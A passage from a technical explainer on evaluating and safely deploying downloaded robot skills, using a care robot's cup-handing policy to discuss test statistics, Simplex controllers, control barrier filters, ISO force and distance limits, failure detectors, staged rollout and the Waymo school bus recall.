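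Atreya and colleagues collected 612 such comparisons of seven policies. After each pair, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, for 4,284 runs in total. The average progress scores from these runs gave a reference ranking. The paired comparisons reproduced this ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

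The result supports testing in many different places, but the comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference ranking came from the same tasks and scenes as the paired comparisons, while the conventional test used different ones. All the laboratories used the same robot setup, a Franka arm on a mobile table, so the results provide little evidence about what happens on a different robot.

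*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to four types of robot, including the G1 humanoid, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. The policy rankings for different robots agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's $W$ of 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. Each type of robot had its own set of tasks, so the low figure reflects differences in both tasks and bodies. But a company that moves a skill to a different robot in a different setting also changes both.

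They also trained each policy further on 100 demonstrations per task. The ranking before this training poorly predicted the ranking afterwards, and some policies moved substantially in the ranking on all three types of robot where they could compare. A developer's high score for the original cup policy is therefore weak evidence about the care company's retrained version.

Tests by a single group can be quite repeatable. *RoboDojo* (2026) tested three policies in three rounds on 18 real tasks, and the standard deviation of overall success between rounds was at most 1.3 percentage points. Several individual tasks varied more, especially those with a lot of contact, such as handing someone a cup.

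RoboArena also screens unfamiliar policies before sending them to the other laboratories. The organisers check a new policy's input and output formats, and then a trained evaluator runs it in a few scenes, ready to intervene. This screening is meant to protect the robots, but it would be at least as suitable for protecting people.

### When the developer's results may count

Suppose the developer reports 2,000 clean handovers, and the care company has 500 clean runs of its own. It would be convenient to add them together. Statisticians have a standard way to count outside evidence partly, which is to give each outside run a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. With no failures on either side, the upper limit becomes

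$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/(n + w\,m)}$$

where $n$ is the number of the company's runs and $m$ the developer's.

| Weight of the developer's runs | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60% |
| 0.25 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.12% |

The company has good reasons to use the developer's test results. If both robots run the same weights, some causes of failure will be the same, such as not recognising a glass cup. Testing is expensive, and ignoring 2,000 honestly reported runs wastes information. The developer may also have tried situations that the company wouldn't think of.

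The weight $w$ is hard to choose because two clean records can't show whether the failure rates are the same or differ by a factor of ten. It has to be based on knowledge of the robots, which mostly supports a low weight here. At the same speed, an arm's energy is proportional to its mass, so contact that was harmless with the developer's arm may injure someone with a heavier one. A camera mounted higher up may not capture the person's fingers behind the cup. Rooms differ in lighting, furniture and the people in them. Lee and colleagues found that even two arms of the same model can perform very differently.

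The developer's runs should count fully only if the weights, robot model, controller settings and gripper are the same, the scenes are similar, and the developer provides a log of every run. The company should still do some runs itself to check that the robot's behavior matches the log. If its engineers have changed the weights, $w$ should be zero for the safety gate.

Failures in the developer's tests are more likely to carry over to another robot than successes are. If the developer's policy dropped cups with handles, the company should test cups with handles, however different its robot is. The company can also use the developer's results to decide which versions to try first, as AnyRank does with simulation results.

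The same question comes up within the company's own fleet. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 60 trials of each task on each of two robots that had supplied no training data, because robots of the same model still vary. If the company tests 20 of its 1,000 robots and finds no faulty unit, the same formula, with robots in place of runs, shows that up to 14% of the fleet could still have a fault that none of the 20 had. The company should therefore do the quick movement check on every robot, even though only a few can go through the long trial.

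### Signs of a misleading test

The most common problem is that test scenes are too easy, often unintentionally. Staff who volunteer for a handover test are awake, have steady hands and know what the robot is about to do. A test report should list the scenes and people the test left out. It should also include results for small changes to scenes where the policy works, since a shift of a few centimetres can make it fail. In RoboLab's simulated tests, policies were very sensitive to shifts of the wrist camera, which somebody could easily cause while cleaning the robot.

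Testing a policy repeatedly from the same few starting positions is useful for comparing versions but gives poor evidence of reliability. *CLIFT* (2026) reused the same layouts for every version and trained each new version on the previous version's test runs. This improves a policy efficiently, but the later scores may partly reflect practice on the test itself, so a buyer should ask for results on layouts the policy has never trained on. *CLIFT* also shows a failure to look for in handovers. With one policy, a bottle slipped from the gripper and tipped over, and the robot continued the movement while holding nothing.

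Unlogged interventions can hide the failures the test is meant to find. If a supervisor steadies the cup twice in 50 runs and the log shows 50 successes, the reported upper limit on the failure rate is 5.8% when it should be 12.1%. Recording video of every run and automatically logging each press of the stop button make interventions much harder to overlook.

Small practical mistakes also matter, and *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) lists its own. Operators reset two scenes incorrectly, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some objects wore out during testing, operators' decisions about when to stop may have affected failure rates, and one camera was out of position for every policy except one. If a long test report lists no such problems, probably nobody kept track of them.

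### A test plan for the cup-handing policy

The care company could start in a simulator, varying the cup, the lighting, the camera angle and where the robot parks. Its engineers would then recreate the worst scenes with a real robot, using cold water and a dummy hand in place of a person. They would reject any version that releases the cup when nothing else is supporting it. STEP or N-SCORE could help them choose the best remaining version.

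The chosen version then goes through the safety gate, with staff in the chair and a supervisor holding the stop button. A sensor in the cup records whether the person has a grip when the gripper opens. The engineers draw the scenes at random from a long list that includes white cups on white tablecloths, weak grips, people who take the cup and then let go, and people who never reach out. They keep some of these scenes out of all training. At two minutes each, 3,000 runs take 100 hours, or five hours on each of 20 robots. Those 100 hours are about two weeks' work for one supervisor, which seems reasonable for a skill that will run 20,000 times a day.

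If the policy releases the cup early on the 1,200th run, it has failed, even with a 97% success rate. If none of the 3,000 runs has an early release, the early-release rate in scenes like these is probably below 0.1%. That could still mean up to 20 early releases a day across the fleet, so the company should not switch the skill on everywhere at once. It could start with a few robots, using lukewarm drinks in lidded cups and a separate mechanism that keeps the gripper closed until someone pulls on the cup.

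## Limiting what the robot can do while the skill runs

A run-time limit is a separate mechanism that overrides a skill when the skill would break a safety rule. For example, it can keep a gripper closed until someone pulls on the cup. The limit works the same way whoever made the skill, and it can block a dangerous command whether the cause is a wrong scaling table, a white tablecloth or a planted trigger.

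A limit works only if its sensors detect the person, the robot can stop, and the skill can't change the limit's settings. The last condition is easy to overlook, since robots have installed add-ons with unlimited privileges before. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, addresses it with new requirements for checksums on safety settings and protection against unauthorised changes (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026).

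### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers have used this idea for decades under the name Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers safely and to update control systems while they run, which is close to the problem of a downloaded skill. It has three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe (here, the cup policy)
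- a simple safe controller that engineers have checked thoroughly
- a monitor that decides which of the two controls the robot.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Some aircraft also have a version of it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a ground-collision avoidance system whose safe controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

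The hardest part to design is the switching rule, because the monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent the harm. If the care robot's arm needs 15 cm to stop, switching when the hand is 10 cm from someone's face is too late. Switching at 60 cm would be safe, but the robot would rarely complete a handover.

The safe fallback controller can also be difficult to get right. For the cup, it might stop the arm, keep the gripper closed and hold the cup level. That is simple enough to check, but it leaves hot tea above the lap of someone who may be about to stand up. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proposes a variant that doesn't require proving the fallback controller safe in advance. The fallback controller supplies a planned sequence of commands, and the system checks each plan while running and keeps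 the last one that passed.

For robots that use large neural networks, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a complement to testing, since such systems cannot yet be completely verified. That seems right for downloaded skills, because the receiver knows even less about the network than its developer does.

### How a safety filter changes a command

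A safety filter makes smaller corrections than a full switch. At each step it takes the skill's command and finds the closest command that satisfies a safety condition. The version that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, put around a vision-language-action model is

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{skill}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $u_{\text{skill}}$ is the command from the skill and $u_{\text{safe}}$ is the command the robot carries out. The state $x$ describes where the robot and the obstacle are. The function $h$, called a control barrier function, is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and $\dot{h}$ is how fast it changes. The function $\alpha$ sets how fast $h$ may fall. At the edge of the safe region, where $h$ is zero, $\alpha$ is also zero, so $h$ must not fall.

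Suppose a robot's hand moves along a straight line towards a person who is sitting still, and has to stay at least 10 cm away. If $x$ is the distance in metres and $u$ the hand's velocity (negative towards the person), then

$$h = x - 0.1, \qquad \dot{h} = u$$

With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ and $\gamma = 2$ per second, the condition becomes $u \ge -2(x - 0.1)$. If the skill asks for an approach at 0.6 m/s, the filter does the following:

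| Distance to the person | $h$ | Fastest approach allowed | Approach the robot carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 0.50 | 1.0 m/s | 0.6 m/s, unchanged |
| 0.40 m | 0.30 | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s, unchanged |
| 0.20 m | 0.10 | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the hand always approaches at the maximum allowed speed, $h$ shrinks as $e^{-2t}$ and never reaches zero, so the hand never crosses the 10 cm line.

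With a larger $\gamma$, the filter interferes less but the robot must brake harder. To stay within the limit, the robot must decelerate at $\gamma$ times its current speed. At 0.20 m from the person, that means 0.4 m/s² with $\gamma = 2$. With $\gamma = 10$, the value Hu and colleagues used, the hand could be moving at 1.0 m/s there and would have to brake at 10 m/s². Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, assume that a mid-sized industrial arm brakes at only 2.5 m/s². Their filter therefore defines $h$ differently, using the smallest distance that would occur if the robot started an emergency stop now.

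The filter may also find no safe command. If the person in the example walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s from 0.60 m away, the condition requires the hand to retreat at 0.6 m/s, but there may be a wall behind it. Parma and colleagues' controller then brakes as hard as it can. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tests a filter that instead carries out the policy's original command. A buyer should ask which of these a product does, because the difference appears only in an emergency.

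### Keeping a distance

ISO 10218 describes two ways to protect people who share a space with a moving robot. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away to stop before contact, while power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. Both come from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification that ISO (2025) has mostly incorporated into the second part of the standard.

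*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the required distance:

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The person approaches at speed $v_h$ and the robot at $v_r$. $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react and $T_s$ the time the robot takes to stop. $S_s$ is the distance the robot covers while braking, which is $v_r T_s/2$ if it slows at a constant rate. The margin $C$ allows for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

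Take a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, a robot moving towards them at 1.0 m/s and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds.

| Distance covered | Robot stops in 0.4 s | Robot stops in 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| By the person | 0.80 m | 1.44 m |
| By the robot before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| By the robot while braking | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Total before margins | 1.10 m | 1.94 m |

Most of the distance is how far the person walks while the robot brakes. Each extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 21 cm, so the company should measure that time with the heaviest load the robot will carry. The margins depend on the sensors. They total 12 cm in that paper's setup, while Parma and colleagues use 25 cm for $C$ alone.

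A handover can't take place at that distance. With Parma and colleagues' settings, the conventional formula lets a robot approach at 0.56 m/s from a metre away, but at only about 1 cm/s from half a metre. The formula always assumes that the person is moving toward the robot at 1.6 m/s, even if they are sitting still.

This caution makes the robot much less productive. In a simulated run of 15,000 seconds with recorded human movements, a robot following the conventional rule completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place route. With a filter that also used the person's acceleration and let the arm swerve, it completed 994. However, the arm strayed far from its planned path and could have hit something else. A second version of the filter, which confined the arm to a narrow region around the path, had 63% less path error on average.

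### Limiting the force of contact

The last half metre of a handover therefore needs force limiting. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit. They treat the body part as a spring of stiffness $k$. At the maximum permitted force $F_{\max}$ the spring has absorbed the energy $F_{\max}^2/2k$, and setting this equal to the energy of the collision gives

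$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}$$

where $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning the mass that actually takes part in the collision.

Suppose the force limit for the chest is 140 N, its stiffness is 25,000 N/m and its effective mass is 40 kg. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kg may move at up to 0.42 m/s, and one of 20 kg at up to 0.24 m/s. If the cup policy came from the lighter arm, a care robot with the heavier one would have to perform the same movement at little more than half the speed, and the policy may never have been trained at that speed.

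The formula assumes that the body part can move away after the impact. If the robot pins a hand against a table, the force lasts and can keep rising. The standard therefore lists separate limits for these two kinds of contact, covering 29 body regions. According to Hartmann and colleagues, companies that rely on force limiting now also have to measure forces and pressures on the finished application. The distance formula is binding in the 2025 standard, while the table of body limits is formally only informative, even though the main text refers to it.

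ISO restricts the standard to workplaces where the public has limited or no access and the people near the robot are working adults, so it was not written for care homes. A force that is only painful to a healthy 40-year-old could break a frail resident's wrist. The care company can use the standard's methods, but it needs lower limits and medical advice on setting them.

### Filters around vision-language-action models

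Since late 2025, several groups have tested safety filters around the general policy π0.5. Most used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks built by Hu and colleagues, in which an obstacle sits near the target or in the arm's way. In their system, a vision-language model names the most dangerous object, a detector locates it in the camera images, and the software encloses the object and the robot's hand in separate ellipsoids, which the filter keeps apart.

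Agarwal extended the protection to the wrist and forearm and tracked obstacles as they moved. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extended it to the whole arm and whatever the arm was holding.

| Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, still obstacles | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8%, 67.5% |
| Agarwal, still obstacles | 83.4% | 27.0% | 60.0%, 60.3% |
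| Agarwal, mostly moving obstacles | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9%, 61.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 runs | 3 of 16 runs | 13 of 16, 11 of 16 runs |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, still obstacles | 76.9% | 8.8% | Higher with the filter |

These improvements are large and need little computing time. Hu and colleagues' filter adds about a third of a millisecond per step. Collisions in simulation can be very slight, because the benchmark counts any obstacle that shifts by more than a millimetre. When Agarwal counted only runs in which the robot itself touched a mostly moving obstacle, the rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%, which would still be unacceptable if the obstacle were a resident's face.

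Filters sometimes raise task success because an unfiltered robot knocks things over and then can't reach its target. But Hu and colleagues' filter lowered success on long tasks from 54.3% to 46.3%. It pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, and the policy then behaved erratically. In tests with still obstacles, the share of runs that avoided the obstacle but didn't finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% with one version of Agarwal's filter. A robot that can't finish its task, such as one holding tea, needs a safe way to end it.

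The mathematics guarantees safety only if the filter's information about the scene is accurate. Hu and colleagues attribute their remaining collisions mainly to misidentified obstacles, poor localisation and ellipsoids that were too small. In one of Agarwal's tests with a moving obstacle, the arm collided in 22.4% of runs when the filter used cameras and in 18.4% when it was given the obstacle's exact shape and motion, so better cameras alone would not have solved the problem. Agarwal's filter also approximates how the arm's links move and applies its corrections only at intervals.

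A filter of this kind can't manage a handover by itself. Agarwal designed the system for objects that the robot should never touch, whereas a handover requires touching or nearly touching a hand. The filter also corrects only the arm's movement, so it won't stop a policy from opening the gripper too early. Wilkinson and colleagues' method can keep a held cup from hitting things, but its proof assumes that the object stays fixed in the gripper, and it has no rule against tilting a full cup.

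### A lock on the gripper

The care company could add a much simpler limit on when the robot releases the cup. A full 550 g cup pulls down on the robot's wrist with about 5.4 N. A small, separate program could allow the gripper to open only after the measured load has stayed below 1 N for half a second, which suggests that someone else is carrying most of the weight. The policy could send a request to open the gripper but could not open it directly.

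If the policy asks too early in at most one handover in 1,000 and the lock wrongly agrees in one such case in 100, then

$$P(\text{early release}) = 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

At 20,000 handovers a day, this is one early release every five days across the fleet, compared with 20 a day without the lock. This estimate holds only if 0.01 is the lock's failure rate in the situations where the policy goes wrong. A cup resting on the arm of a chair might trigger the policy's release as if it were in someone's hand, and the chair would also take the load off the wrist, so the lock could fail at the same time. Engineers should test such cases deliberately.

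The limits should be on during the 3,000 acceptance runs, because a filtered policy behaves differently from an unfiltered one. In Agarwal's tests, the filter corrected about a quarter of all steps. The log should record every correction and every refused release. The company should investigate the refused releases even if no one got wet, because a clean result might mean only that the lock blocked many unsafe releases.

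### Detectors that warn of failure

A filter needs a rule that someone can write down, such as a distance limit. Failure detectors are meant to recognise from the policy's internal values or its movements that a run is going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector for vision-language-action models that computes a failure score at each step and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers calibrated the threshold on successful runs, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs, such as 5%, should trigger an alarm. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that this type of guarantee covers only successful runs that resemble those used for calibration.

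In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting on the alarms helps. They saved the simulator's state at many points during 1,562 runs, restarted it from those points more than 128,000 times, and compared letting the run continue with switching to a scripted recovery movement. They separately calculated what would be lost by stopping and starting again.

A detector similar to SAFE, set for a 5% false alarm rate, had a rate of 26.5% on new tasks. A simpler detector, which raised an alarm when the hand stopped making progress, was also set for 5% and had a rate of 7.25%. It caught 88% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220. At 20 steps a second, the rate Hu and colleagues used in their simulations, the alarm came a little over four seconds before the run timed out. That was usually too late to save the attempt. Only 34 of the 66 failures had a point from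 which carrying on or the recovery movement was likely to work, and the last such point typically came at about step 64.

They also calculated how many false alarms a detector can afford if each alarm stops the robot and starts the task again. Slightly simplified, the break-even rate is

$$f^{*} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{average saving per failure}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}}$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that fail. For the progress detector, $p$ was 13.7%. Measured in resets, the average saving was 0.079 and a false alarm cost 1.24, so $f^{*}$ was about 1%, far below the actual 7.25%. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at once could afford only 2.0% to 3.3%. A rule that simply stopped every run at step 168 cost less than the progress detector.

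These figures count lost time but not injuries, and every failure in the study was a run that timed out in simulation. Many more false alarms would be worth accepting if an alarm prevented a scald, but the alarm would have to sound before the gripper opened. A cup released 30 cm above someone's lap lands in about a quarter of a second, so the lock protects against early release far better than an alarm does.

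The safe response to an alarm depends on the task. The scripted recovery in the study sometimes lowered the arm and opened the gripper, which is sensible when the robot is holding a wooden block but dangerous when it is holding hot tea. A detector that identified the type of failure could help choose a response, but this doesn't yet work well on unfamiliar tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports real-robot tests in which a detector identified the right type 54% to 57% of the time on familiar tasks and 13% to 22% on new ones, where guessing would score 20%.

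### When stopping makes a robot fall

A walking robot needs power to balance, so cutting its power, the classic last resort for a dangerous machine, can make it fall on someone. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Siemens with a Unitree G1, the humanoid that UniStore serves. They surrounded a small work area with a conveyor and a light curtain, which detects anyone who steps through, and sent the robot a wireless command to halt while staying upright.

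The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, and the worst-case total, including detection and transmission, was about 1.1 seconds. In that time a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 metres. Stopping mid-step takes longer because the robot has to put its foot down first, and stopping too sharply can cause a fall.

When Ding and colleagues interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, the robot came to a balanced standstill every time. Twelve trials without a failure are encouraging but compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The team could assess the sensors and the safety computer with established methods, but they had no failure rate for the robot's own balancing software, so they don't claim certification for the complete system. They describe learned monitors that predict whether a robot can still stop safely. These monitors can reduce the risk, but they don't provide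 the failure rate that certification requires.

ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. The draft covers both legged robots and wheeled robots that balance, but it excludes non-industrial settings such as care homes. A care company can avoid most of the problem by choosing a base that stays upright without power.

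### Harms that involve no excess force

A robot could obey every limit on distance and force and still hand a resident somebody else's medicine, or bring tea to someone who can't swallow safely. To block such actions, a system has to identify the object and the person, and check what that person should receive.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that accepts rules in words, including rules about collisions and the order of steps. The filter reduced collisions both when it was given the exact positions of obstacles and when it worked from camera images, but with images, collision rates remained high on two tasks, grabbing and wiping. The tests didn't include giving the right item to the right person, so they provide no accuracy figure for the medicine case.

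A semantic check can go wrong even on a simple question. In 6 of Agarwal's 624 simulated runs, the filter protected the wrong object because the vision-language model had named the hazard incorrectly. If checks in the care company's fleet failed at roughly that rate, about 1%, they would make about 190 mistakes a day. Such a check is also a neural network that nobody has fully verified, so it can't serve as the simple, trusted controller in a Simplex design.

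For medicine, barcodes are a better solution. The robot's own software can scan the barcodes on the cup and the resident's wristband, compare both with the prescription list and refuse to start the handover unless they match. This check still fails if a nurse puts the wrong pills in a correctly labelled cup, or if two residents have swapped wristbands. Until the company has tested it as thoroughly as the gripper lock, its robots should carry drinks and leave medicine to the staff.

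## Releasing a skill to a fleet, withdrawing it and answering for it

Suppose the cup policy has passed its 3,000 test runs with the gripper lock on, and the care company wants to use it on all 1,000 robots. Even a 0.1% failure rate would mean about 20 failures a day. A 5.8% rate, which fifty clean trials would not rule out, would mean about 1,160 a day. The number of failures before somebody stops the skill depends on how the company releases it.

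### One fault on every robot

The average number of failures a day is the same whether the failures are unrelated or share a cause, but their timing can be very different.

If each handover independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the fleet will have roughly 11 to 29 failures on almost every day, and somebody will notice on the first day. The average would still be 20 failures a day if the policy worked perfectly except on one day in 1,000, when something changed in every home at once (a supplier delivered a new cup, say) and every handover failed. But the fleet would then typically run for years without a failure before having 20,000 in one day. A two-week trial would have only about a 1.4% chance of including such a day.

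Real faults mostly fall between these extremes. The company can avoid some of the worst days by never changing anything on all its robots at once. This applies to cups, trays and camera mounts as well as software.

### Releasing the skill in stages

A staged release gives a skill to a few robots first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. It can start with shadow mode, in which the policy computes commands from live camera images and joint angles, but the robot logs the commands without carrying them out, and staff hand out the drinks as usual.

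Shadow mode is an easy way to find gross errors. The log would show if a policy commanded huge movements because of a wrong scaling table, or commanded the gripper to open while the cup was still on the trolley. It can't show how a resident responds to the robot, because the resident is responding to a nurse. Shadow runs therefore shouldn't count as clean handovers.

Next, ten robots each hand real drinks to residents 20 times a day for five days, making 1,000 runs. If none fails, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean up to 60 failures a day across the fleet. The acceptance runs gave a tighter limit of 0.1%, but staff sat in the chair for those, so this stage tests whether the results hold with residents. The robots should be in ten different homes and include some that did poorly in the movement check. The five days should include a weekend, when there are more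 visitors and different staff.

By the same formula as in the trials, $(1-p)^n$, these are a policy's chances of getting through the ten-robot stage, and a later five-day stage with 100 robots, without a failure:

| True failure rate | Passes 1,000 runs | Passes 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | Practically never |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 90% |

The larger stage would almost certainly catch a policy that fails once in 1,000 handovers, but one that fails once in 100,000 would probably pass both stages. The company therefore has to keep monitoring the skill after it has reached every robot.

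Counting the releases that the gripper lock blocks can give an earlier warning. Under the earlier assumptions, the lock blocks about one release in 1,000 handovers, so blocked releases are about 100 times as common as early releases. If the rollout pauses after four blocked releases in 1,000 handovers, a policy with the expected rate will cause an unnecessary pause about 2% of the time. A policy that tries to release too early ten times as often will trigger the pause about 99% of the time.

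The stopping rules could look like this (the limits are invented):

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The gripper opens early, the arm hits someone or a drink lands on someone | Switch the skill off on every robot |
| The lock refuses four releases within 1,000 handovers | Add no robots until engineers find the cause |
| Task success falls below 85% over 1,000 handovers | Add no robots until engineers find the cause |
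| A robot sends no log for a day | Switch the skill off on that robot and leave its missing runs out of the count |

The company should set these rules before the first stage. Stopping gets harder as the release grows, because homes begin to plan their staffing around the robots. The engineer on duty should be able to apply the first rule without asking anyone.

### What rollback can't undo

Rollback returns a robot to the software version it ran before, so the robot has to keep the old weights together with their scaling table, configuration and controller settings. It should switch versions only when its gripper is empty, and the company should then check which version is running.

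How quickly the company withdraws a policy matters a lot. If the fleet's 20,000 daily handovers are spread over twelve hours, it makes about 28 a minute. Suppose a change in the homes makes the policy dangerous in 2% of handovers. If the company withdraws it within ten minutes, five or six dangerous handovers will have happened, compared with 400 after a full day.

Silicon Language's automatic rollback restores only the software, so returning to earlier weights can't undo an injury such as a scald. Liu and colleagues point out that rollback doesn't cover physical consequences and can't recover the time and energy a trial has used.

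Reinstalling the old version may not restore everything else either. The new skill may have written wrong object positions into a map that other skills use. Engineers may have moved the camera for the new version, so the old version no longer works with the camera's position. The old version may also contain a security flaw that the update fixed. And if care homes have stopped scheduling staff for the tea round, withdrawing the skill could leave residents without drinks. A first release has no earlier version to return to, so the homes need to remain able to have people carry the cups instead.

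The company should practise a rollback on the ten robots while nothing is wrong.

### The Waymo school bus recall

Driverless cars have already had a fault of this kind. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reported it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Some cars stopped or slowed for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on before the bus had finished its stop. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect.

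The fault came from an interaction between old and new software. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. A test of the new prediction method alone might well have missed the fault.

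| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo found through its own monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix goes out to all affected vehicles in stages |
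| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault. If all 3,067 cars were in service for the roughly 60 days before the last citation, each car would have received a citation about once every 42 years on average. The owner of just one car would probably never have discovered the fault.

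Waymo took 56 days from the first known event to get the fix onto every car, although it owned all the cars and knew what software each one had. The update itself took 12 days. A developer whose skill has gone to forty care companies may not know which robots have it. The developer or the store should therefore keep a list of receivers to warn, and each receiver should record which version runs on which robot.

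The fix did not end the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the update, according to its entry for the 2026 query. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and is still open.

The fix may still have had an effect, because the period before it lasted about two months and the period after it nearly a year. With 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next ten (invented numbers), most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. NHTSA's entry gives neither a total nor a rate per mile, so nobody can do this calculation with the real figures. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came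 After the Software Fix* (2026). That is somewhat reassuring, but citations are an incomplete measure, since the first known event didn't lead to one.

At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigators, describes a Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January 2026. The car's software then sent a remote human assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

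So a fix can remove one cause of a dangerous event while another keeps causing it. If the care company repairs a fault that made the gripper open early, it should then count every time the gripper opens early, not only the cases that look like the old fault. It should also restart the staged release, since the repaired policy is a new version.

### Whose verdict should count

A store, an independent tester and the robots that already use a skill can each judge whether it is safe.

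Every upload goes through the store, so its operator can scan them all and remove a bad skill from sale everywhere at once. If the store serves a single robot model, as Unitree's does for the G1, the operator could also test each skill on the right hardware. But an operator that earns money or attention from a large catalogue has a reason to approve skills quickly, and it doesn't know the buyer's rooms, cups or residents, so its refusal of a skill should count for more than its approval.

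An independent tester has less reason to favour the skill if the developer doesn't choose and pay the tester. The main problem is capacity. Testing 1,000 skills as thoroughly as the cup policy was tested would keep ten robots busy day and night for more than a year, and many of the skills would have new versions by then. Independent tests make most sense for skills that involve touching people or carrying something dangerous. Less testing could be enough for a dance, provided that nobody stands near the robot.

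Reports from other receivers come from real use, and there can be many of them. But they arrive only after other people have taken the risk, and they may come from robots quite different from the buyer's. RoboEarth's developers left open whether ratings based on robots' experiences could ensure safety.

The care company shouldn't average the three verdicts, because safety needs a separate pass-or-fail check here too. Any one negative verdict should block the skill, and it should be approved for the receiver's robots only if it passes the receiver's own trial.

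### How Silicon Language scores a skill

Silicon Language has the most explicit proposal for using robots' reports. A robot that has tried a knowledge packet uploads a review with a description of the setting, its logs and the change in its performance. The server combines the reviews into a fitness score:

$$F = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\ \sum_{k} w_k\,\Delta_k^{(r)}$$

$R$ is the set of robots that sent reviews, and $|R|$ is their number. $\Delta_k^{(r)}$ is the change in robot $r$'s performance on measure $k$ from its own earlier performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values always mean an improvement. The index $k$ covers task completion, efficiency and resource use. The fleet's operator chooses the weights $w_k$, which add up to 1.

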